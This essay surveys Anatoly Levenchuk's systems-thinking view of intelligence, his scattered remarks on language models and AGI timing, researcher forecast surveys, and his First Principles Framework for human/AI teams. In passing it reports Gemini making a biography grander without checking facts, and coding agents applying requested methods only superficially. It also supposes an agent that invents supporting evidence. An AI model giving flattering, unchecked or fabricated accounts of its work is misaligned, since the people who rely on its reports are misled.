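# Anatoly Levenchuk on large language models and the arrival of general intelligence after ChatGPT

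## Who Levenchuk is and how he understood intelligence before ChatGPT

Anatoly Levenchuk, born in 1958, is a Russian consultant, teacher and textbook author who specializes in systems thinking, which describes the world as systems whose parts are themselves systems. He also writes about artificial intelligence. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people have argued about whether programs like it lead to machines with general intelligence. Their answers depend a good deal on what they think intelligence is. Levenchuk was lecturing on his own account of intelligence by 2020.

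Levenchuk trained as a chemist in Rostov-on-Don, led a group of programmers there and moved to Moscow in 1989 to work as a management consultant, according to TechInvestLab's *Levenchuk Anatoly*, a biography from 2000. He spent the 1990s helping to set up Russia's securities market, and in August 1999 he founded TechInvestLab, which began as an incubator for internet companies. He later moved into engineering. Ontolog Forum's *Anatoly Levenchuk* lists him as principal consultant on the reform of systems engineering in the nuclear industry from 2008 to 2011, and as founder of the Russian chapter of INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering. He is scientific head of the School of Systems Management and of Aisystant, which teaches engineers and managers, and he has written textbooks on subjects from systems engineering to natural and artificial intelligence.

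### Where he publishes, and what a blog post is worth

Levenchuk writes the blog *Laboratory Log* on LiveJournal under the name "ailev". *Левенчук Анатолий*, his speaker page for the Russian software-quality conference SQA Days, gives the blog's age as almost twenty years. A Telegram channel carries copies of the posts, and he also writes on the forum systemsworld.club. He publishes most of his commentary on current AI developments in these places first.

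A textbook is a better guide to Levenchuk's settled views than a post, because it contains what he is prepared to have other people learn. His posts are informal, and some include text he did not write. In *Новая Gemini 2.5 pro обо мне, любимом* (roughly, "The new Gemini 2.5 Pro on my own dear self"), Levenchuk (2025) pasted in a flattering biography that Google's model had written of him, joked about the merits it had added, and pointed out that the words were not his own. Even his settled views are provisional. In *Toward an Ontology for Third Generation Systems Thinking*, Levenchuk (2023) describes what his school teaches as guesses that have survived criticism so far and that the school will correct when they fail in use.

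The posts, however, are better evidence of when he held a view, because each one is dated. Aisystant can revise an online course at any time, and the course pages that give his fullest account of intelligence are undated.

### The terms of the debate

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. An LLM is trained to predict text, and can then answer questions, write and code. ChatGPT is a chat program built on an LLM. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.

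The terms "reasoning" and "agent" describe what people add to a language model or hope to find in it. Reasoning is working through intermediate steps before answering, whether a user's prompt, the model's training or an outside tool causes those steps. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. For example, a model is an agent in this sense if it edits a faulty program, runs it, reads the error and tries again, rather than just answering one question about the program.

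A timeline is a person's expectation of when AGI will arrive, given as a date, a range or a probability. Saying that AGI is possible or that AI is improving does not give a timeline. Someone can believe that machines could in principle do everything people do and still not expect it to happen this century.

### Intelligence as the handling of new problems

In the abstract of a July 2023 talk, reproduced in Analyst Days' *Intellect stack for engineers and managers*, Levenchuk defines intelligence as "the cognitive skill of problem-solving". He uses "problem" more narrowly than most people do. The abstract is about problems at work that the engineer's or manager's textbooks do not describe.

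Aisystant's course text *System thinking as a strong/universal/common* defines intelligence as the ability to turn problems into tasks. A task is a unit of work with a known method and known resources, which a manager can hand to one person who has mastered the method. A problem is a situation in which it is unclear what to do, because one doesn't know which method applies or even what kinds of objects to think about. Turning a problem into tasks starts with strategizing, which means finding a method that might overcome the problem. Planning then divides the use of that method into tasks and assigns resources to them. Once only tasks remain, people complete them using applied skill.

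On this account, intelligence varies in how wide a range of subjects it can handle and how fast. It is also separate from skill in any particular field. According to Aisystant, someone who learns systems thinking gets past difficulties in management, singing or thermal engineering more quickly, but still has to learn the applied methods to become good at any of them.

The same text contrasts applied intelligence with strong intelligence, which it describes as "comparable to human, potentially universal in relation to the subject area". This is the closest these courses come to defining AGI, and it differs slightly from the usual definition, which counts the tasks a machine can do. A machine that had stored a good method for every job people now know how to do would come close to AGI by that count, but on Aisystant's definition it would have shown no intelligence until it met a situation for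 which it had no method. Aisystant's *Intellect Stack and Self-Development Stack*, an introductory course page, makes the related argument that even if someone could invent an applied theory for every new problem, no single person could know them all.

In his 2023 abstract, Levenchuk writes that people have roughly the same level of ability from birth "if compared, for example, to cats", but that the gap between a jungle native and a systems engineer in a very successful start-up can become dramatic. He attributes the gap to learning, particularly learning that comes from neither professional education nor age. The abstract includes no measurements to support these claims. The school's courses are based on this premise, which a psychologist who thinks people differ a good deal in ability before any schooling would reject.

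### The intellect stack

Levenchuk thinks people should learn the intellect stack, an ordered set of general thinking disciplines that make up a strong intellect. The 2023 abstract lists sixteen, from the bottom up: conceptualization, composure, semantics, mathematics, physics, concept theory, ontology, algorithmics, logic, rationality, research, aesthetics, ethics, rhetoric, methodology and systems engineering. The course pages give the same sixteen in the same order, with small differences in translation, such as "coherence" for composure. Composure is the ability to keep one's attention where one chooses. Ontology is the study of what kinds of objects a subject contains and how they are related, and methodology is the study of ways of working.

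Aisystant calls these transdisciplines because each supplies concepts and principles to several other fields, as mathematics does for physics and chemistry. They are stacked so that each is easier to explain with the help of those beneath it. The lower disciplines are more abstract and harder to connect with any particular situation. Aisystant describes the order as approximate and the whole as a lattice of interwoven disciplines, so the list is not a procedure in which thought starts at conceptualization and moves up to engineering. A critic might reasonably ask what the word "stack" then adds. The reason for placing physics directly above mathematics is obvious, but it is harder to see why ethics should need aesthetics beneath it, and the course pages do not argue the case step by step.

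The disciplines work by directing attention. In the 2023 paper Levenchuk describes students who learn to pick out objects according to an explicit list of types, at first deliberately and later automatically. Aisystant arranges the types in levels. A description of one company's sales department is a model. The concepts of management, which apply to any organisation, belong to a meta-model. Concepts such as system or method, which apply to organisations, aircraft and cows alike, belong to a meta-meta-model, and the stack supplies the concepts at this level. To check a description for gross mistakes, the student asks which of these most general types each thing in it belongs to.

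Levenchuk uses scissors to show what such a question can bring out. For the person using them, scissors consist of a cutting unit and a handle. For the factory that makes them, they consist of two halves and a screw. Both divisions are correct, but they don't match, because each half contains part of the cutting unit and part of the handle. Someone who asks for "the parts" without saying whether the scissors are being used or made may therefore get the wrong list.

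### An unfamiliar problem, worked through

Aisystant mentions an IT specialist who has to make sense of transport operations and does not know where to start. Suppose lorries are leaving a depot late and the specialist has to fix this. Forty lorries arrive between six and ten in the morning, but the depot can load only six an hour. The specialist's experience suggests looking at the dispatch software.

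Semantics comes first, to establish what "late" is measured against. The drivers count from the moment they arrive, while the customers want every lorry gone by ten, so the two groups mean different things when they complain of lateness.

Ontology is the study of what objects there are. The depot can be divided into the parts it is built from (a yard, some loading bays and a computer system) or into the parts that do its work (whatever does the loading and whatever releases the lorries). The second division is the one to use, because a queue exists only in the depot at work. The specialist can now calculate the queue. Lorries arrive at ten an hour and leave at six, so it grows by four an hour. At ten o'clock sixteen are still waiting, and the last leaves at twenty to one.

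Research and rationality require the specialist to test the first guess in a way that could prove it wrong. If the software were causing the delay, lorries would be waiting while bays stood empty. The specialist checks at nine o'clock, finds every bay busy, and drops the guess.

What the depot should change depends on what "late" means. If the problem is that drivers wait, booked arrival times will nearly eliminate it, because the lorries will come at six an hour and each will go straight to a bay. But the last one will still leave at about twenty to one, so the customers will be no better off. For all the lorries to leave by ten, the depot must load ten an hour, which requires more bays or more crews. Deciding which complaint should count for more is partly a matter of ethics, and persuading the drivers or the owner to accept the answer is a matter of rhetoric. Methodology is used to choose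 a way of working, such as booked arrivals, and systems engineering is used to turn it into changes to the depot. The remaining tasks are to write a booking page and redraw the rota.

An experienced depot manager would have reached the same conclusion in ten minutes and might never have heard of the stack. Aisystant's reply is that managers reason logically and draw on ethics even though they rarely notice it. That is probably true, but it makes the theory hard to test. If every good decision counts as a use of the stack, whether or not the person has studied it, then good decisions can't show that studying it helps. Levenchuk himself holds that a theory should be accepted only if it survives attempts to refute it. A better test would compare people who had taken the courses with similar people who had not, as both worked on problems new to them. The closest evidence on his conference page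 is Sergei Pchelyakov's account of a single project that he ran himself. In a June 2020 talk, a follow-up to one of Levenchuk's, Pchelyakov said the project was 20% behind at its midpoint and, with the help of these methods, ended almost 20% ahead of schedule.

### People, machines and organisations

The definition of intelligence doesn't mention a brain. Aisystant defines an agent as a rational person, and adds that "today such an agent can be AI", or an organisation of people and AIs. (This differs from the usual sense of "agent" in AI, since it requires rationality and leaves out tools.) On the same page, the company also says that everything has some intelligence, to varying degrees. The account is therefore meant to cover machines as well as people, though the teaching based on it is for people, and the 2023 abstract addresses engineers and managers.

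The page is less clear about how far machines have progressed. It accepts that AI systems can be agents, but for now it reserves the term "intellectual agent" for educated people and describes modern AI systems as "getting closer". One possible reading is that an AI may already fill an agent's role without yet having a strong intellect, but the text does not spell this out. Neither remark includes a date or a probability.

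The definition also leaves open how a machine might acquire a strong intellect. Someone who accepts all sixteen disciplines could hold either that a neural network will learn them from its training text, since people have written down a great deal of logic and ethics, or that engineers must supply them separately.

### The record before November 2022

Levenchuk had worked on the technical side of AI well before ChatGPT. His conference profile lists AI projects among those he has led, and Ontolog Forum links to TechInvestLab's source code for an editor of formal ontologies, which people write by hand in a logical language to describe the kinds of things a subject contains. Many once expected this work to lead to AI. It is a different approach from training neural networks, but we can't be sure what he expected of neural networks just because he built tools for ontologies.

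Two abstracts of Levenchuk's talks, from August and October 2020, are more relevant. In them he presents systems thinking as a way to manage collective attention in complex projects, and places it in an "intelligence stack", a set of modern transdisciplines for enhancing intelligence. He means the intelligence of engineers, managers and entrepreneurs, and neither abstract mentions neural networks or AGI. No dated text of his from before November 2022 that discusses them has been found, so it remains unknown what he thought was possible at that time, or when he expected it.

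The stack had also changed by the time the list of sixteen appeared. In 2020, systems thinking was one of its transdisciplines. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, it was no longer listed under that name, and systems engineering was at the top. So the general idea that training in a set of very general disciplines strengthens the intellect predates ChatGPT, though the particular list of sixteen may not.

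## What he wrote about language models and AGI timing from 2022 to 2024

No dated blog post by Levenchuk on language models or AGI has been found from the period between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2024. The best evidence from those years is his textbook *Systems Thinking*, which he was rewriting in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. He mentions AI fairly often in the book, usually in half a sentence while discussing another subject. These remarks are about AI or neural networks in general, and he connects none of them to a particular language model or its release.

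### Dating the textbook

The author's blog address in Aisystant's *Introduction* to the course is Levenchuk's, so the book is his. According to the *Introduction*, he rewrote the book in January 2023 and started another version in May. By December he had finished the first eight of its twelve sections, and the text had roughly doubled in length.

This history helps to date undated pages. In December 2023 Levenchuk made "method" the main term of the course. His July 2023 abstract on SQA Days still describes the intellect stack as a set of cognitive practices, whereas Aisystant's page on strong intelligence uses "thinking methods" throughout, so he probably gave that page its present form in December 2023 or later. Aisystant's *Conceptual Minimum of a Modern Person* is easier to date because Levenchuk says there that the course presents systems thinking as of 2024. Either page may contain older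 or newer sentences, and both are English versions of a Russian text, so a single word is weak evidence of when they were written.

Levenchuk also explains why he kept rewriting the book. In January 2023 he wanted it to match changes in engineering and management, such as the move to continuous development and the disappearance of requirements engineering. In May he banned students from treating a process as a system, which meant redoing an example about social dancing. The December changes were mostly clarifications, examples and exercises. He doesn't list AI among his reasons. This is weak evidence about his opinions, since he comments on current AI elsewhere, but it suggests that he saw no need to rebuild the course because of ChatGPT in its first year.

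### Whether a language model is enough

Levenchuk does not answer the question directly for language models in these chapters. His closest remark is about superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond human ability. In the *Conceptual Minimum* he lists things that people might create with the help of systems thinking, including an airliner, a purebred sheep and a community of Tolkien fans. The last item is a superintelligence made as "a hybrid of computer intelligences and human intelligences". Such a superintelligence includes people, so it differs from a machine that can do whatever people do. But he lists it without an argument, and he may not have meant that every superintelligence must be a hybrid.

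He argues more fully about tools, writing on the same page that people no longer think with just their brains, because they use notes, models and computers. He says computers also get help, from other computers and perhaps from people, including long-dead people whose books they read. He considers a "naked thinking brain" or a "naked thinking computer" weaker than the same thinker with its tools.

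This rests on what philosophers of mind call the 4E thesis, that thinking is embodied, embedded, enacted and extended. Roughly, some of a person's thinking happens in the body and in the things the person uses, as when someone does long division on paper. If that is right, it would be odd to compare a neural network alone with a person alone. It would be fairer to compare an engineer who has a notebook and a spreadsheet with a model that has the same tools.

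This does not make a language model only one component of AGI, because Levenchuk does not argue that a network without tools must fall short however capable it becomes. Similarly, an engineer who works better with a spreadsheet is still generally intelligent without it.

Some people were building mixed systems before ChatGPT. Columbia Engineering's *What’s AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023) describes a search tool that the computer scientist Vishal Misra made in 2021 with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. It lets cricket fans question a large database of match statistics in ordinary language. GPT-3 interprets the question, and the scores come from the database instead of the model. The tool is good evidence for using tools with language models, but it provides little evidence about general intelligence because it only answers questions about cricket.

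Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, was much more sceptical. In *Is ChatGPT Real Progress Toward Human-Level AGI?*, published in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Goertzel (2023) put the progress at "not much, perhaps just a teensy bit", because he thought ChatGPT lacked the core of cognition. If he was right, attaching databases and calculators to a language model would not be enough, because the core would still be missing. Levenchuk's remarks about tools don't answer this objection, because they explain why a good thinker does better with tools and so assume that the system can already think. No reply by Levenchuk to Goertzel has turned up, nor has any published response to Levenchuk.

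Other researchers took nearly the opposite view in the spring of 2023. They thought GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete AGI because it solved new and difficult tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law without special prompting. Levenchuk defines intelligence by how well someone handles new problems in any subject, so results like these should count for something with him. How much they count depends on whether the model had to work out the question itself. He uses "problem" to mean a situation in which nobody yet knows what to ask, whereas the question in an exam or coding exercise has already been formulated. A high score on such exercises therefore doesn't show whether a model is good or poor at handling problems in his sense.

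### Meaning without definitions

Levenchuk says that AI has changed one of the sixteen disciplines in his stack. In Aisystant's *Intellect-Stack and Systems Thinking*, he writes that distributed representations are transforming semantics, as an alternative to semiotics, the study of signs. In a description built from discrete signs, "loan" is a single symbol, and a thing either is a loan or is not. A neural network represents the word as a long list of numbers. Each number also helps to represent many other words, so the list for "loan" can be close to the one for "mortgage" and further from the one for "gift". Language models represent words in this way, so this remark bears more directly on how they work than his others do.

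The same page gives the example of a bank handbook which states that minors are not granted loans. To apply this rule, someone has to decide who is a minor if the customer comes from a country with a different age of majority, which of the bank's dozens of similar products are loans, and at what moment the bank has granted one. Levenchuk adds that the rule might be a bad translation from Tamil. He thinks it would be a mistake to leave these questions to the programmer who implements the rule, because they are not about software.

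In 2011 somebody would have had to answer all of these questions before a computer could apply the rule. A GPT-4-era model could take the sentence as written and offer a plausible answer to each one. This advance removes one reason for writing formal definitions by hand. But the bank still needs someone to decide what the rule means, because if the model treats an overdraft as a loan in one branch and as something else in another, two seventeen-year-olds get different treatment.

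### Reasoning

In the *Introduction*, Levenchuk contrasts fast "thinking on rails" with slow, difficult reasoning in a "cognitive wilderness". The rails are patterns, including step-by-step deduction, that a person has practised until they run automatically. When no such pattern applies, the person has to search for a way forward by any means available, perhaps with a computer model. In the *Conceptual Minimum*, he calls such searches rare exceptions.

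A common complaint about language models is that they only reproduce patterns from their training text. For Levenchuk, good thinking consists mostly of reproducing the best-known patterns, in people as well, and he prefers this to making up weak patterns afresh for each problem. This seems to conflict with his definition of intelligence as the handling of new problems, but he argues that the patterns are very general, so they make an unfamiliar situation partly familiar. For example, a student who has never seen a fish farm can still ask what larger system it belongs to and what it is made of. A critic who accepts this can't object merely that a model has learned patterns, and would have to argue that the patterns are too narrow or that the model fails to use them when circumstances change.

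He also wants people to write down their reasoning. Systems thinking as he teaches it has an informal part, in which people guess at solutions, and a formal part, in which they criticise the guesses and keep those that survive. Students write everything down, mostly in tables whose columns fix the type of each entry. He writes that anyone who thinks hard without making notes or models is "definitely doing something wrong".

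Language models acquired something similar during these years. Users found that a model often did better if they told it to write out its steps before answering, and in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem at length first. There is no known comment by Levenchuk on o1. Written steps give a model what he recommends to people, a record that later steps can build on or correct, but they don't supply the explicit types. A model could write twenty steps about a pair of scissors, count the screw as a part in one step and the handle as a part in the next, and fail to detect that it had switched from the factory's scissors to the user's.

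Machine learning also raises a difficulty for Levenchuk's view of how a thinker gets these abilities. He holds that people must learn the disciplines of the stack roughly in order, as they learn arithmetic before integrals, and he mentions "curriculum learning", the machine-learning term for presenting easier examples first. But developers mostly trained GPT-4-era models on large mixtures of elementary and advanced text, and the models picked up a good deal of both. The order may matter for people, who have limited time and attention, without being necessary for machines. Levenchuk allows for many routes through the stack, but on this page he is planning courses for human students.

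### Agents

Levenchuk is more definite about agents. He counts AI systems as agents, and one phrase in the *Introduction* even includes them among those "with strong intellect". That is hard to reconcile with Aisystant's statement that for now only educated people are intellectual agents, unless the phrase is about what kinds of agent could think in this way.

Levenchuk's practical advice is about dividing up work. In Aisystant's *Intelligent agents in systems* he warns that agents, whether people, organisations or AI, are complex, hard to describe and hard to predict. He recommends writing down what you know about each one before dividing a project's thinking among them. For example, if a lorry depot wanted an AI agent to decide when each lorry may leave, the manager would first record what the agent can see, what it may change, whom it answers to and how it has behaved so far, and would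 do much the same for a new dispatcher.

One could object that treating the two alike hides the main difference between them. A dispatcher who has released five hundred lorries correctly will very probably get the next one right. A GPT-4-era model might do the same five hundred correctly, then make a mistake because a driver's note was worded unusually. The manager can write down that weakness too, but only after learning to look for it, which experience with human staff won't teach.

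Levenchuk also expects a strong intellect to keep learning. On the page about strong intelligence, he writes that a manager with stronger intelligence is the better manager because they pick up the applied methods they need as problems come up. GPT-4 could follow a manual pasted into a conversation, but the network itself did not change, and a new conversation began without the manual. An agent built on such a model would have needed a memory outside the network to meet his standard over months of work. This fits his general view that thinkers need tools, and it is a more specific reason to regard a language model as a component than any he gives.

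### When he expected AGI

In these chapters Levenchuk gives no date or range for AGI, no probability, and no condition of the form "once models can do X". On pace, he says that AI systems are getting closer to educated people. He also dates the new dawn of AI to 2012, when deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) took off, and says that in 2011 computers could neither talk well nor see properly.

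Levenchuk brings up 2012 to explain why students should learn the best current methods of thinking and avoid old textbooks. For the same reason, he observes that basic methods of thinking, which used to last for centuries, can now change within one long life, so people should expect to retrain. He doesn't extrapolate from 2012 through ChatGPT to predict when AGI will arrive.

In a third remark, in the *Conceptual Minimum*, Levenchuk writes that people at work will use computers with universal algorithms, meaning AI, and with less universal ones, meaning ordinary corporate software. He probably means that one AI program can help with many kinds of work, while a payroll system only does payroll. The remark could be mistaken for a claim that AGI has already arrived, because elsewhere in the course "universal" is a near-synonym of "strong", and strong intelligence is his nearest equivalent of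 AGI. That reading would contradict what he says about educated people.

Even sceptics could have agreed that AI was "getting closer". Goertzel thought ChatGPT had contributed very little, but allowed that it might have contributed something. The scientists in Columbia Engineering's article could also have agreed, though they thought in April 2023 that algorithms would not surpass people any time soon.

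### How researchers' forecasts moved

Many AI researchers did give dates in this period, and their answers changed considerably. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) compares two surveys, one from before ChatGPT's release and one from after. The first, in the summer of 2022, received replies from 738 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The second, in October 2023, received 2,778 replies from researchers across a wider set of six conferences and journals.

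Respondents to both surveys estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were to disregard whether anyone adopted the machines and to assume that scientific work continued without major disruption. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged forecast reached 50% in 2060 for the 2022 survey and in 2047 for the 2023 survey, a shift of thirteen years. It had shifted by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The 2023 forecast also gave a 10% chance by 2027.

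The researchers expected machines to take much longer to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave this a 50% chance by 2164 in the first survey and by 2116 in the second. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet in 2023 the two forecasts were 69 years apart. Either many respondents did not think the question through, or the word "occupation" brought to mind obstacles that "task" did not. The forecasts for both questions moved earlier between the surveys, which is better evidence that researchers changed their minds than any of the four dates is of when AGI will come.

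### What changed after ChatGPT

No one can check whether Levenchuk's predicted dates for general intelligence moved in this way, because none are known from before ChatGPT or from the two years after it. It is also unclear whether his definition of intelligence changed. The 2020 abstracts discuss strengthening intelligence but don't define it, so the problem-solving definition he gave in 2023 may be old or new.

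His view of who or what can think is better documented. According to the *Introduction*, the book's seventh edition, published in 2022, added "deanthropomorphized" thinking, which doesn't assume a human thinker. He then developed courses on methodology, systems engineering and system management, and revised the book to match them in January 2023. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so the seventh edition very probably came first. He cites findings in physics, biology, engineering and management to support the change. He had apparently accepted that a rational agent need not be human before ChatGPT was available as an example.

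## What his later work says language models still need

In about May 2025, Levenchuk asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who Anatoly Levenchuk was and got a flattering biography. Earlier large models had invented an answer and made him a famous footballer, but this one included his school and his books. Levenchuk was most amused by the model's printed reasoning, which first described him as "just a Russian systems guy" and then replaced this with something grander because it seemed dismissive. In the passage he quotes, the model corrects its tone and emphasis without checking any facts.

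Levenchuk wasn't sure what verb to use for what the model had done, and half-jokingly suggested "calculate", since it certainly wasn't "saying" anything. He also ruled out flattery, because the model could not know he was the one asking. These remarks are too slight to count as a theory of language models. He also wondered where the model had got its claims about him, and his next large work is partly about making people answer that question.

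### The framework and its patterns

Levenchuk's later work is the First Principles Framework (FPF), a specification he publishes in the GitHub repository ailev/FPF; other people's copies preserve earlier versions. In the July version, Levenchuk (2026) calls it a "standards-style pattern language" for making the reasoning in difficult engineering, research and management work explicit, so that others can review and improve it. He recommends FPF for projects that have "outgrown one clever conversation".

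The specification grew from 37,534 lines in September 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026. By May it was seven megabytes and had roughly 3,195 section headings, according to Forgeplan's *FPF*, an introduction for outsiders. Levenchuk doesn't expect anyone to read it through. Users can give the file to an AI assistant, describe a project and ask for help in plain language. So he already trusts models to find the relevant part of a long technical text and apply it to a case they haven't seen.

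A pattern describes a recurring problem and a solution people can adapt. Each FPF pattern starts with the problem frame (the working situation) and the problem (what goes wrong in it). The forces are competing considerations that the solution has to balance. A conformance checklist lets a reviewer see whether someone has applied the solution properly. The *FPF Authoring Conventions & Style Guide* requires thirteen parts, including worked examples and common mistakes. Some of its rules account for the fact that language models often read long files in fragments. Every heading carries the full address of its pattern, and a closing line marks the pattern's end, so a model can detect when a fragment breaks off halfway.

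*Alignment & Bridge across Contexts*, a pattern republished by FPF Reference, addresses the mistake of assuming that a word means the same thing to different teams because it is spelled the same. Each team needs its own sense of a word, but the teams also need some common labels. The pattern's solution is a written card that relates two senses of a word. Anyone who claims the senses are nearly identical must provide evidence, and anyone who claims less must give a counter-example.

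### Meanings, claims, evidence and decisions

FPF treats every meaning as local to a "bounded context", such as a team or a field. In Forgeplan's example, a company's marketing team counts 10,000 users, its database holds 6,000 and its support desk is handling 800, and all three figures are correct. Anyone who uses a figure from one context in another has to write down how the two senses are related and what gets lost.

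The September version of *First Principles Framework (FPF)* (Levenchuk, 2025) divides trust in a claim into three parts, written ⟨F, G, R⟩. F is how rigorously the claim is expressed, G is where it applies, and R is how well the evidence supports it. A chain of claims is only as reliable as its least reliable claim. If a team scored the reliability of three linked claims at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the chain would score 0.3 rather than the average of 0.7.

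A claim with no evidence attached gets the lowest assurance level, L0, and nobody should rely on it for a decision. The April 2026 *Preface (non-normative)* explains this by comparing a party guest list with a flight manifest. The guest list may be incomplete, so a missing name proves little, but an airline treats anyone missing from the manifest as not on board. Researchers can treat their knowledge like the guest list, but decision-makers have to treat it like the manifest. Gemini's statement that Levenchuk had "significantly influenced a generation" of managers would be L0 until someone attached evidence for it.

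FPF also distinguishes between evidence, permission and work. For example, a good test report isn't permission to buy something, and a purchase may be authorised but never made. When a team still has several options, it records one of four results: choose, reject, probe (find out more first) or reroute the question.

### How the purpose changed in ten months

| Version | Stated purpose | Role of AI | Credit line |
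|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Model complex systems, manage changing knowledge and make assurance auditable | None described | "with LLM assistance" |
| January 2026 | Much the same, in a text for both people and language models | An assistant that reads the file and works within the user's framing | "with LLM assistance" |
| July 2026 | Make the reasoning in difficult work explicit and reviewable, including work shared by people and AI | An assistant, or one of several participants in the work | "with AI-agent assistance" |

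The September readme mentions language models only in its credit line. By January, in *First Principles Framework (FPF)*, Levenchuk (2026) wanted users to load the file into a chatbot to steer it away from "generic marketing/management/pop-psychology boilerplate". He warned that it "will not think instead of you". The user remains the principal, who frames the problem, and the model is an agent that follows that framing. His complaint at this point was about the quality of the model's thinking, which he expected to become clichéd unless someone steered it.

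The complaint changed in March 2026. A copy of Levenchuk's *First Principles Framework (FPF)* (2026) from that month, with 60 saved revisions, still has the LLM credit and describes an architecture for thinking. Another copy from the same month, with 68 revisions, credits "AI-agents assistance" and addresses "mixed human/AI teams". It recommends FPF for when the bottleneck is "no longer raw ideation, but coordination". Levenchuk doesn't explain the new credit. He may have moved from chatting with a model to working with agents that edit files. With either credit, readers can't tell which sentences he drafted himself, although he puts his name to all of them.

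Levenchuk (2026) explains the change in the April version of *First Principles Framework (FPF)*. Stronger models make "local reasoning" less scarce, he writes, but people still have to select among options, delegate safely and keep meanings stable. The same readme contains his only known statement about AGI from 2025 or 2026. He lists "A stronger AGI / LLM makes FPF unnecessary" among unreasonable expectations, but doesn't define AGI there or say when he expects it. The corresponding sentence in July is about "stronger AI".

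By writing "AGI / LLM", he applies one argument to two quite different things. The argument is plausible for a language model that reasons well but cannot manage a project. An AGI in the usual sense could manage the project too, since coordinating and reviewing are intellectual tasks that people do. However good its judgement, someone would still have to answer for the result and give it permission to spend the money. That is a case for FPF even with AGI, but a much narrower one than Levenchuk makes.

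### Three senses of "reliable"

Suppose an engineer has to choose a pressure sensor for forty unattended pumping stations where winters are very cold. Two AI agents are helping, one with purchasing and one with testing, and both report that sensor X is reliable. The engineer wanted a reliable sensor and is ready to order forty.

FPF first requires them to name the object and the question. The object is the sensor at work in a station, and the question is whether it will last five years there without maintenance. The purchasing agent had called X reliable because the supplier delivered 98 of its last 100 orders on time, so it now has to acknowledge that its claim was about the supplier's deliveries.

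Each of them then writes down what they mean by "reliable" and in what context. The testing agent means an average of 200,000 hours between failures in a laboratory at 25°C, while the engineer means still working after five winters outdoors.

Next they fill in a Bridge Card for each pair of senses that the decision depends on. The card has thirteen fields, including the kind of relation, a congruence level from 0 to 3, what gets lost, and which uses the relation does and doesn't allow. The purchasing agent's sense and the engineer's are disjoint, at level 0, because a punctual supplier can deliver a bad sensor. The agent has to drop the word and write "on-time delivery". The laboratory sense partly overlaps with the engineer's, at level 2. It leaves out cold, damp and the lack of maintenance, and the counter-example is a seal that holds at 25°C and cracks at −30°C. These two senses may share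 a label, but nobody may substitute the laboratory figure for the field requirement.

So no field evidence supports the claim that X will last five years in a station, which puts the claim at L0. Even at face value, the laboratory figure is discouraging. Five years is 43,800 hours. If sensors fail at a constant rate of one per 200,000 hours of use, the share still working after five years is e^(−43,800/200,000), or about 80%. Around eight of the forty would fail, even without allowing for the cold. The engineer records "probe" instead of "choose", and asks for a cold-chamber test and the supplier's field records.

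FPF calls this mistake the string-equals fallacy, and the pattern is meant to catch it. The fallacy had made two agents appear to confirm what the engineer needed to know, though neither had addressed it.

A careful colleague could have found the mistake by asking each agent what it meant by "reliable", and a 2026 model might well ask without any framework. The card is more useful a month later, when another agent that missed the conversation reads "reliable" in the project files. But someone has to fill it in honestly. An agent that wrote level 3 and invented the supporting evidence would make the same mistake look official. Levenchuk warns that careless users will get confident nonsense, only better structured, and he considers FPF too cumbersome for small tasks where feedback is quick and easy to get.

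### Do capable models still need outside review?

Capable agents may still need someone to check their work, because they can follow the form of a method and miss its purpose. In *agentic testing*, the software engineer Luu found that agents told to use a particular testing technique mostly wrote their usual tests inside a new framework or applied the technique superficially. When Luu specified formal methods, which prove that a program has certain properties, the agents mostly proved irrelevant ones. An agent with FPF attached could fill in Bridge Cards just as superficially. That is a reason for outside review, but it also casts doubt on how much a written method helps by itself.

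Evidence also suggests that models now need less help, including with software architecture, which is close to the work Levenchuk has in mind. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) tested models on rewriting the collaboration system of a real product that kept crashing. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, between the two human reference scores of 89 and 96, while the older Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5. This is only one codebase, but the result makes the January worry about clichéd thinking look dated, at least for engineering. It is weak evidence about the later worry, because the task did not involve coordinating people with different needs.

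OpenAI's practice fits that later worry better. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that spent five months building a product for which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. The team estimated that this took about a tenth of the time writing it by hand would have taken, but still described the arrangement as "Humans steer. Agents execute." This is close to Levenchuk's division between principal and agent, though the team's choice to keep people in charge doesn't prove that the agents needed them.

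It is still unclear how far success on well-defined tasks carries over to messy, real-world ones. *what the hell happened with agi timelines in 2026* lists the nature of this gap as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

### Whether anyone has tested the framework

No controlled test of FPF has been found. Haft, a tool that adds decision records and checks to coding agents, is built on FPF. This shows that programmers can turn the patterns into software, but not that FPF improves their decisions.

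The nearest comparison is *Nine Claude Code frameworks, three tasks, three judges* (2026), a blind test of nine setups for Anthropic's coding agent. All used the same base model, and *AI Coding Tool Benchmark* lists one setup as having no add-ons. Three AI judges made 756 judgments on a new feature, a bug fix and a reorganisation of existing code. The top four setups were statistically tied. Add-ons that tell an agent how to work may therefore differ less in effect than their makers hope, though Levenchuk would expect FPF to help least on short coding tasks.

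In the April readme, Levenchuk calls it unreasonable to decide whether to adopt FPF only by benchmark results from other organisations. He thinks adoption is usually justified by the framework's fit with the structure of the user's problem. That is partly fair, since a result from one company may not transfer to another. But under FPF's own rule, the claim that FPF improves decisions stays at L0 until someone attaches evidence.

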